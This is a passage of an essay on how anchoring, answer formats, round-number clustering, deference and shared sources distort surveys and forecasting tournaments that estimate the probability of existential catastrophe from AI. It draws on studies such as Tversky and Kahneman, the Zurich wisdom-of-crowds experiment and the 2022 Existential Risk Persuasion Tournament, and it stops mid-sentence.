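In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 gave a median of 45%, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

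*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated four other anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people. Before estimating the height of Mount Everest, for example, some people read that it was higher than 2,000 feet and others that it was lower than 45,500 feet. On all four questions, the two groups' estimates differed by more than one standard deviation. But participants could reasonably have treated those numbers as hints, and obviously random numbers have a less reliable effect. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated a well-known experiment on arbitrary numbers and prices and found a much weaker effect than the original study had.

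Anchors affect experts too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents inspect and value a house, and varied only the listing price in the information pack. Agents who saw a listing price $18,000 higher valued the house about $7,000 higher on average. Estate agents find out what houses sell for, but people who estimate the risk of extinction never get that kind of feedback, which is a reason to expect anchors to affect them at least as much.

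If an anchor had the same proportional effect on estimates of AI risk as the wheel had on answers to the African question, showing 5% to half of a group and 50% to the other half would make their median estimates differ by about 16 percentage points. This is only an illustration, since nobody appears to have run the experiment.

### Anchors in risk surveys

Organisers sometimes supply an anchor themselves. Conjecture showed its staff a public forecast, and participants in the 2022 tournament received a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Memos that attendees of the Summit on Existential Security read before its survey could have had a similar effect. In a small organisation, staff can be anchored even if the form contains no number, because most of them already know what the director thinks. Bensinger worried about this in his own survey.

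Published results can anchor answers to later surveys. AI Impacts' median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and by 2023 many researchers had probably seen the figure in the news. The invitations also linked to earlier rounds, although AI Impacts notes that the linked pages did not display extinction prominently. Earlier results can't explain the 5% in 2016, because that was the first round.

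Respondents also anchor on their own earlier answers. Someone who has just entered 70% for loss of control will probably start from 70% when next asked about AI catastrophe of any kind, and add a little. The two answers may then be closer together than if different people had answered each question.

A forecast shown in a survey can be evidence, unlike a random number from a wheel. A person who sees that skilled forecasters say 20%, and lowers their own answer from 60% to 45%, may be reasoning well. But the survey then no longer measures what the group thought without the forecast. Suppose 20 colleagues have a mean of 60%, see a forecast of 20% and each move a third of the way towards it. Their published mean will be about 47%, and a reader who combines it with the 20% forecast will count part of that forecast twice. Organisers can avoid this by asking for an answer before showing any figures,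 then asking again afterwards and publishing both sets.

### A percentage or "1 in X"

The scale from 0 to 100 is an anchor in almost every survey, and it gives little help with small probabilities. For example, the instructions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, but describe everything between 0% and 50% only as more likely not to happen than to happen, so the same description covers 49% and one in a million.

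The organisers of the 2022 tournament tested how much anchoring and answer format affect estimates. They surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, reports in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

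The all-cause figure fell by a factor of 750,000, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that was due to anchoring. The organisers changed the examples and the format at the same time, and people who had already answered once may have taken the new question as a sign that their first answer was too high. To separate these effects, researchers would need to divide people at random into four groups, answering either in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without the examples.

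The format alone could have lowered the answers. People generally think "5%" sounds less risky than "1 in 20 people", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), so someone might express the same level of worry with a smaller probability when writing a frequency than when writing a percentage. It is also much easier to write 1 in 15 million than 0.0000067%, and the same paper suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%.

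The examples probably mattered as well. When the organisers removed the least likely ones and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only mean that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depend on which examples the organisers chose.

The experiment could mean that high estimates of AI risk are partly products of the percentage scale. Someone who believes that extinction is possible but very unlikely may answer a few per cent, because that seems natural on a scale from 0 to 100. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, she told a New York Times podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%.

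Katja Grace disputes this reading in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels they should type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. She also asks what the many answers of 10% and 50% mean if 5% means something tiny. She notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. She would also expect people who think more about the subject to come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but AI researchers who have thought a lot about it give similar or somewhat higher figures.

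Her last argument is the weakest, since a researcher can think about AI for years without comparing it to lightning. Her first is stronger than the public survey makes it look. That survey's median fell from 5% to almost nothing, but this doesn't show that most people who said 5% meant almost nothing. Suppose 11 people answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. If the lowest six switch to 1 in 15 million and the rest keep their answers, the median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, even though only one of the six had said 5%. To check whether this happened, a reader would need both of each person's answers.

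The same point limits how much a change of format could alter AI Impacts' results. On its general question in 2023, 53% of researchers gave answers below 10%. If all of them meant one in a million, the median would fall from 5% to one in a million, but the mean could fall by only about five points, from 16.2% to about 11%. Grace concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better written as tiny fractions of a per cent, but says that this hardly matters for the median or the mean. It would greatly change the geometric mean of odds.

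The lower figures are not obviously more accurate either, and respondents who switched formats may have replaced a number that was too high with one that was too low. If the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, and the rate stayed constant, humanity could expect to last about a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, and although people are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, they have also built nuclear weapons.

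### Tests with known answers

The public's answers are weak evidence of how experts would react to the new format. Experts on AI risk often have a figure in mind before the survey starts, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so both groups would probably change their answers less. But even if the new format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, compared with 750,000 for the public, a median of 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters, and no such test appears to have come out since.

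A more promising approach is to ask about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from bee and wasp stings in the United States, and see which format gives the most accurate answers. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats were producing more accurate forecasts than others. The experiment had collected only a few hundred people's answers by then, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. He also said nobody knew whether thinking hard about a small probability gives a better answer than a quick guess.

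A format that helps people estimate deaths from bee stings might not help them estimate the risk of extinction, which has no statistics to learn from. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

Organisers of small surveys can easily have the form show "1 in 20" after a respondent types 5% and ask whether that is what they meant. This shows the respondent both formats without suggesting a new number. It would catch some people who typed 5% to mean "very unlikely", and give readers more confidence in the answers of those who kept 5%.

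### Round numbers

People tend to answer in round numbers, which exaggerated the difference between two versions of AI Impacts' question. This is a bigger problem in small surveys, because with 20 respondents, one person's answer can make the median jump.

Suppose 20 colleagues give these answers:

| Answer | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

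The tenth-lowest answer is 10% and the eleventh is 20%, so the median is 15%, an answer nobody gave. If one person torn between 10% and 20% had typed 20 instead of 10, the median would be 20%, and if one of those who typed 20 had typed 10, it would be 10%. Either change would move the mean, which is about 21.7%, by only half a point.

When answers cluster on round numbers, the median can also stay the same while opinions change. Suppose six people answer 1%, eight answer 10% and six answer 50%. If three of the people at 1% move to 50%, the median stays at 10%, although the mean rises by more than seven points. An organisation that polls 20 people every year and reports the median can therefore show a doubling when one person has changed their answer, or no change when three have changed theirs drastically. Publishing how many people gave each answer avoids both errors.

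Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argue in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some people answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. Five such answers in a group of 20 would raise the mean considerably, even though the people who gave them did not mean that catastrophe was as likely as not.

Rounding also discards information that good forecasters have. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied the effect of making forecasts less precise and found that precision generally helped forecasters most when they described very small probabilities, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. His example of a difference that matters for policy is 5% versus 2%, so the finding doesn't show that anyone can tell one in a million from one in ten million. It is still a reason to avoid a form whose lowest option is "under 5%".

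### Persuasion at the Harvard event

The Harvard event of March 2026 used such a form. The audience chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", before and after hearing Nate Soares argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with a moderator for about 35, and then took questions. The moderator raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the organisers could match the earlier and later answers of 89 people.

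The median answer among the 89 respondents was in the 40–60% range before the event and in the 60–80% range after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the second figure as 70%, but that is the midpoint of the range respondents chose, not a number they entered. Because the ranges are 20 points wide, the median either stays the same or moves by at least 20 points. The apparent rise of 20 points is larger than the change in most people's views. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down, and the mean rose by only about six points.

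The ranges may have raised the answers. Five of the seven options were above 20%, and the middle one was 40–60%, where the median fell before anyone had spoken. People often take the middle of a list to be the normal answer. In a 1985 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, 16% of German adults reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the top option. When the bottom option was "up to two and a half hours" and the rest covered longer times, 38% chose one of the longer times. A similar effect may explain some of the gap between the Harvard audience and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, who filled in a blank box.

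The rise during the event could have come from persuasion, anchoring or both. Anchoring happens when hearing a high number or a confident conclusion raises someone's estimate, even if they have not been persuaded by a new reason to think the risk is high. Soares gave the audience both reasons and a confident conclusion. His talk was based on a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its title works much like an estimate close to 100%.

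The results fit either explanation. Newcomers moved up the most, as they would if the arguments were new to them, but people who know little about a subject also tend to be easier to anchor. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. The organisers see this as a sign that beliefs really changed, but an hour in a room with a confident speaker and a worried audience could also have had this effect. The organisers acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously.

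People's first answers may also have acted as an anchor, in the opposite direction. The audience answered the same question twice within about an hour, and most people could probably remember what they had ticked. Someone who wanted to appear consistent would have ticked the same answer again, so the survey may have missed some of the persuasion.

An experiment could separate these influences by randomly dividing an audience into four groups. The first would hear only the arguments, the second would see only the speaker's estimate, the third would get both and the fourth would get neither. If the arguments were the main influence, the first group's answers should change almost as much as the third's. Asking everyone again a month later, when they had forgotten their earlier answers, would show how much of the change had lasted.

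## How much information a small group of colleagues carries

People who work together often read the same essays and hear the same talks. If they are wrong about AI risk, they are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so a survey of 22 of them may contain far less information than 22 independent opinions would. Chance also affects a survey that small, but its effect is easier to measure than the effect of shared errors.

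### Chance error

Sampling error is the difference between a random sample's result and the whole population's result that is due only to which people happened to be drawn. Suppose the 22 answers to one of Conjecture's questions were a random sample from a large population. The 7th and 16th lowest answers would then form a roughly 95% confidence interval for the population's median, meaning that intervals constructed this way would contain the true median in about 95 samples out of 100.

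Each person drawn has a 50% chance of being below the population's median, like a coin toss coming up heads. The median can be lower than the 7th answer only if six or fewer of the 22 people are below it, and 22 coin tosses give six or fewer heads 2.6% of the time. The chance of missing at the other end is also 2.6%, so the interval contains the median about 95% of the time. The method works however skewed or clustered the answers are, but the interval can be wide. For the 20 colleagues in the earlier round-numbers example, whose median was 15%, it runs from the 6th answer to the 15th, or from 5% to 30%.

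The usual measure of uncertainty in a mean is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. The 59 answers from the Summit on Existential Security had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, so the standard error is 24.2 / √59, or about 3.2 points. The interval within two standard errors of the 34% mean runs from 28% to 40%.

Both calculations assume that the respondents were drawn at random from a much larger population. A company that employs 25 people and gets 22 answers has surveyed nearly its whole staff. With a staff of N people and n answers, the usual standard error is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is about a third here and zero if everyone answers. The median can be bounded without assuming random sampling. Whatever the three missing people would have said, the median for all 25 lies between the 10th and 13th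 of the 22 ranked answers.

Sampling error therefore hardly matters to a reader who wants to know what this company's staff think. People might type a different number on another day, but much of that noise averages out. If each answer varied by about 10 points from day to day, independently of the others, the mean of 22 answers would vary by about two points. It is harder to tell from these answers what AI safety researchers in general think, because the company chose whom to hire and its staff are not a random sample of the profession. The interval from the 7th to the 16th answer therefore doesn't apply to the profession either.

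These intervals also don't measure bias. If something about the workplace added 20 points to everyone's answer, the spread of answers wouldn't change, so the interval would be just as narrow but 20 points too high.

### The effective number of opinions

Averaging improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel out. If one person's estimate is 15 points too high and another's is 10 points too low, their average is only 2.5 points too high. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares.

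The effective number of opinions measures how much of this benefit is left. It is the number of independent answers that would carry as much information as the related answers a survey received. Call each person's error the gap between their answer and the right one, and suppose that over many questions these errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error). Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of the mean's error adds up n terms for the individual people and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

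variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The mean of m independent answers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation of errors | 22 answers | 59 answers | 2,704 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 59 | 2,704 |
| 0.05 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
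| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of opinions can't exceed 1/r, however many people answer. At a correlation of 0.5, asking 37 more colleagues would add less than a tenth of an opinion to the original 22. Adding one equally accurate outsider to the 22 instead, with errors unrelated to theirs, would raise the total from 1.9 to 2.9, but only if the analyst gave the outsider about a third of the weight. In a plain average of all 23 answers, the total would rise only to 2.1.

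Answers can be good even when their effective number is low. Twenty-two excellent forecasters with the same excellent information might count as only two independent opinions, but those two could be more informative than a hundred independent guesses.

Nobody can measure r for estimates of existential risk. On a forecasting site, an analyst can compare many people's forecasts with the outcomes of hundreds of questions and see how often the forecasters erred in the same direction. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe is a single question with no outcome yet, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

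The spread of the answers can't replace those missing outcomes. Each person's error has a part that the whole group shares and a part that is their own, and r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. The shared part moves every answer by the same amount, so the spread shows only the personal part. The Summit's attendees disagreed widely, but they could still all have started from a figure that was much too high or much too low. If r were 0.2, the typical distance between their mean and the right answer would be about 12.5 points instead of 3.2, and if r were 0.5, it would be about 24.

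### Shared sources and deference

Colleagues can make the same mistake because they have read the same work. Many people who work on AI risk know Joseph Carlsmith's six-step model. If the model leaves out something that would make catastrophe much less likely, everyone who relied on it will be too worried, even if they never discussed it.

Colleagues also influence each other directly. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) explains that this adds random variation that no ordinary standard error includes. Two groups of similar people can end up with very different beliefs because of who happened to influence whom. Two safety organisations could therefore report 20% and 70% even if they hired similar people and gave them similar things to read.

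The simplest kind of influence is deference, which means adopting someone's view because you trust their judgement. Suppose Elena, a senior researcher at an organisation of 20, puts the risk at 80%. Nine colleagues have worked out their own views, which average 30%. The other ten are new and don't have a view, so they copy Elena's answer. The mean of the 20 answers is 57.5% and the median is 80%, but only ten people formed their own view, and the mean of their answers is 35%.

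The ten new employees deferred to Elena, so her opinion now has 11 times the weight of anyone else's, and the survey is less informative than it would have been without them. If the ten distinct opinions were independent and equally accurate, the mean of all 20 answers would be only as precise as the mean of about three independent answers. Leaving out the ten employees who deferred would make it as precise as the mean of ten.

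Each of those ten employees may have been reasonable, since a newcomer who has to bet on the outcome should probably give Elena's view a lot of weight. The mistake is to average their answers as if each were an independent judgement.

Effective altruists often distinguish a person's independent impression from their all-things-considered belief. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines the first as what the person would believe if they gave no weight to what other people believe. It can still include other people's reasons, as far as the person knows them. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account who disagrees and how trustworthy they seem. According to the forum's reference entry *independent impression*, Gregory Lewis earlier called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

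If survey answers will be averaged, it is better to ask for independent impressions than for all-things-considered beliefs. Averaging already takes other people's views into account, so averaging all-things-considered beliefs counts those views twice. Despite the name, independent impressions are not statistically independent. Two people convinced by the same essay can both report an independent impression of 60%, and if the essay is wrong, both will be wrong for the same reason.

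The Summit asked only for "the probability", so respondents had to choose which kind of belief to report. Some people who publish estimates say which kind they chose. In a footnote to *broad timelines*, one forecaster explains that they usually give probabilities closer to the view they would hold without deferring, so that others don't defer to a number that already includes deference. The forecaster also acknowledges that the two kinds of belief are hard to separate for someone whose views come from talking to many different people.

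*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to name the person whose view they have adopted, and says this would also help with p(doom). Its author also promoted a survey in which 91 readers of two online forums said, in October 2022, whom they deferred to about when advanced AI would arrive. The most common answer was themselves. That suggests less deference than in the example of Elena, but people who had formed their own views may have been more willing to reply. Some respondents also named people who may themselves defer to someone else on the list, which would hide part of the deference.

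An organisation could ask its staff for both numbers and let them tick "I have no view of my own". In Elena's organisation, that option would have removed the ten borrowed answers.

### Experiments on social influence

Experiments can show what happens when people see each other's answers, if the questions have known answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran one with 144 students in Zurich, described in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. The students sat in separate cubicles, in 12 sessions of 12 people, and estimated six quantities five times each, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. For two of the questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's mean after each round, and for two they saw everyone's answers. They earned money for answers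 close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

The students who saw other people's answers moved their own closer together, but their groups became hardly any more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues called this the social influence effect and reported two others. In the range reduction effect, the group's answers shifted so that the truth was nearer the edge of their range. The researchers scored each group of 12 by counting the answers above and below the truth and taking the smaller number, so a group scored 6 if its answers were evenly split and 0 if everyone was too high or everyone was too low. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not. In the confidence effect, people became surer of their answers as the group converged, even though the group had barely improved.

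This influence was mild, because the students did not argue, had no authority over each other and had no reason to please each other. Colleagues at a small organisation face all three pressures. However, Lorenz and colleagues found weaker effects on easier questions and among people who were more confident of their answers, so they did not claim that influence is equally harmful everywhere.

The psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that individual students had become more accurate. The Zurich team agreed, and explained in Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), *Reply to Farrell*, how this can happen without any improvement in the group. A simple identity connects the two:

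squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

For example, suppose the truth is 30 and two people say 10 and 70. Their mean is 40. After seeing each other's answers, they say 35 and 45. Both are now closer to the truth, but their mean is still 40. An outsider who assumed the truth was between the two answers would be right if they saw the first pair, but wrong if they saw only the second. Rauhut and colleagues called this "collective tunnel vision".

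Becker's dissertation reports that influence can make a group more accurate, based on an experiment with 1,360 people recruited online, most of them in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, where everyone saw the average answer of the same number of neighbours, two rounds of influence cut the standard deviation of the answers by 43%, as in Zurich. But the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10%, and the average individual's error fell by 23%. The group improved because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, and so pulled the others towards them. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group.

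In the centralised networks, one person had far more connections than the others. The group became more accurate when that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's estimate as the truth, and less accurate when it was on the other side. The gain in decentralised networks was less reliable than the first experiment suggested. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals improved but the group's mean did not change appreciably.

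Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total, including the one in Zurich. They found that whether centralised or decentralised influence works better depends on how the first guesses are spread. When a quantity has no upper limit, a few first guesses are often far too high, and these can badly distort the group's mean. Centralised influence tends to help in that case, because a single influential person is unlikely to have made one of those guesses. Decentralised groups do better when the first guesses are spread more evenly. The advantage of centralisation probably matters less for a mean of probabilities, because nobody can answer more than 100%.

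These results don't support a general rule against colleagues talking before a survey. Discussion can spread good information and may correct misunderstandings. But Becker's groups improved because the more accurate people were less swayed by others, and nobody knows whether this is true of AI risk. Employees who stick to their estimates may know more, or they may be senior, stubborn or publicly committed to a number. An organisation where everyone listens to the director resembles a centralised network, so its average may mostly reflect the director's view.

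If a group starts with a shared bias, social influence can make that bias harder to see. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people move towards the most common answers and appear to agree on a value that may be far from the truth. Comparing answers from before and after a discussion would show how much the group converged, but not whether it moved closer to the truth.

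### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit's organisers polled attendees before the event, so their survey covered a community rather than one employer, but it raises many of the same questions. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the 59 published answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

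Part of the spread in estimates comes from respondents interpreting the question differently and so counting different futures. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

Attendees agreed much more closely about when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The middle half of attendees put the year by which it had a 50% chance of existing between 2031 and 2036. One commenter on the results compared this with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the corresponding range for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ and AI advanced a lot between the surveys, but the commenter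 thought the results differed mainly because of who took part. The Summit range is so narrow that attendees probably agreed partly because they shared sources, although people can also agree because the evidence is clear.

Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). So even if attendees had all picked up the same view of timing from each other, it would explain little of their disagreement about risk.

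Another commenter, posting as Jan, argued more broadly that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had then told them to read memos by some of the most prominent supporters of those ideas before polling them. The published summary presented the results as agreement among leaders and key thinkers in the field. Jan thought that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that the survey mostly amplified already influential voices.

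The survey organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views, but thought Jan had overstated the effect of the memos. The event's organisers recommended some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended memos received fewer votes than others. Many attendees had thought about these questions long before the event. The survey organiser also thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't have the full data to check.

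The dispute over the memos was mainly about priorities. Jan's example was AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. The survey asked whether the community should spend more or less on various problems, including this one, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to spend more on takeover. If the memos changed any answers, they probably changed these spending answers most. The memos could also have raised the risk figure a little, since some respondents may have counted a permanent dictatorship as human disempowerment, but neither side claimed that this happened.

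The criticism of the guest list affects the risk figure more directly, but the direction is unclear. A third commenter named five groups with distinct views on AI risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. More people from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the average, and more academics lowered it. The third commenter was more concerned that the survey gave equal weight to leading thinkers and to people with much less influence on the field. He or she suggested judging the guest list by whether it included each group's strongest critics of the consensus.

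If the survey software recorded when each person answered, the organisers could compare answers given before and after the memos came out. If both groups gave the same estimates and priorities, the memos probably had little influence. A difference would be harder to interpret, because people who reply promptly may differ from people who need reminding.

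## Comparing people with different expertise

Adding outsiders can improve a group's average estimate more than adding colleagues can. But outsiders usually have different expertise from the group, so whoever combines the answers has to decide whose knowledge should count for more. This is hard for AI risk because the question has several parts and no profession covers all of them.

### Four parts of one question

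Suppose people lose control of AI and it causes human extinction by 2100. For that to happen, somebody must build sufficiently advanced AI by then, people must fail to control it, governments and companies must fail to contain the damage, and the damage must kill everyone instead of most people. Farah and Greg each give a probability for every step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

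| Step | Farah | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 80% |
| People fail to control it | 40% | 20% |
| Institutions fail to contain the damage | 50% | 25% |
| The damage kills everyone | 20% | 10% |
| All four (extinction) | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Farah's figure is at most twice Greg's at each step, but her final answer is nine times his. Moderate disagreements about individual steps can compound into a very large disagreement about the final answer.

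Machine learning researchers probably know most about the first step, since they build today's systems and can see what still limits them. That doesn't make them experts on controlling much more capable systems, which is what AI safety researchers study. Political scientists and historians know more than either about how quickly governments respond to new dangers. People who study epidemics, weapons or food supplies would be better able to judge whether a disaster could reach every island and remote village.

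Turning all this knowledge into a probability takes another skill. Superforecasters have shown it on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, usually within a year or two. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, but people who forecast very well in one field don't necessarily do so in another. We therefore can't tell from these findings whose estimates of extinction risk to believe.

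### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to combine these skills. Their 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters, worked on the questions from June to October. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said the organisers had first spent about six months on definitions, so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. Extinction, for example, included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

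Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could change their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations, accurate forecasts of near-term events and, on longer-term questions, correct predictions of what other participants would say.

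Karger gave these results in the same interview:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which an advanced AI system arrives | 2046 | 2060 |
| Year by which AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
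| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Natural causes, such as an asteroid, lead to extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The experts and superforecasters differed by only 14 years about when advanced AI would arrive, and both groups expected it well before 2100. They also roughly agreed on how likely a catastrophe would be to lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity gives 25% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical person believes. So the groups probably disagreed mostly about what happens between AI's arrival and a catastrophe, including whether people can control advanced AI and how well institutions respond.

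A follow-up survey supports the same conclusion. Among participants who answered it, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 2% for experts and 0.225% for superforecasters. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the medians were 6% and 1%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so agreeing about timing would have removed only a small part of the relative gap.

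The two groups' near-identical answers about natural causes count against the idea that experts exaggerate every small probability. Similarly, the blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* that both groups used past data sensibly and gave similar answers where it existed, as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. He says they disagreed about things that had never happened. However, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Their answers on AI may therefore have depended partly on how fragile they think the world is.

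The medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed. Among superforecasters, the highest answer on extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero. David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, one of the lowest published, would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of them. Most of the AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Some of this variation means little, since many of the tiny answers may just mean "negligible". Even so, a participant's group was not enough to predict their answer with any precision.

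### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, and neither group moved the other's views much. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if people had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

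The pattern of extreme forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The misjudgement of other people's views is stronger evidence, but it may only show that worried people spend time with other worried people. Superforecasters were better at predicting other participants' views mainly because they were better at predicting each other's, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years.

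The format may also have been part of the problem. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and felt hardly any connection with teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames.

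### Who the experts were

"Expert" can cover people with very different knowledge. McCluskey wrote, in an account Alexander quotes, that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the people he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so other teams may have included such experts.

The experts and superforecasters also came from different social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and many of them see extinction risk as a priority. Suppose that people who had attended a meetup gave a mean estimate of 10% and everyone else gave 1%, regardless of expertise. The experts' mean would then be 4.8% and the superforecasters' 1.8%, even though expertise had no effect on the estimates.

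The real effect could be smaller or larger. The 42% covers experts on all the risks, and the share among AI experts alone may have differed. Some people also go to these meetups because their work has already convinced them that the risks are serious. Comparing only the experts and superforecasters who had never attended one would show how much of the gap remains.

Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Spending months debating extinction with strangers is a more unusual choice for a busy scientist than for a superforecaster. The commenter suspected that the scientists who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. Nobody measured this, but personality tests could be used to measure it in a future tournament.

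### How the mix of people changes the pooled figure

Anyone who wants a single figure from the tournament must decide how much each group counts. If the two medians get one vote each, the result is (3% + 0.38%) / 2, or 1.7%. But 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered the question. Weighting each median by the number of people behind it gives a lower figure:

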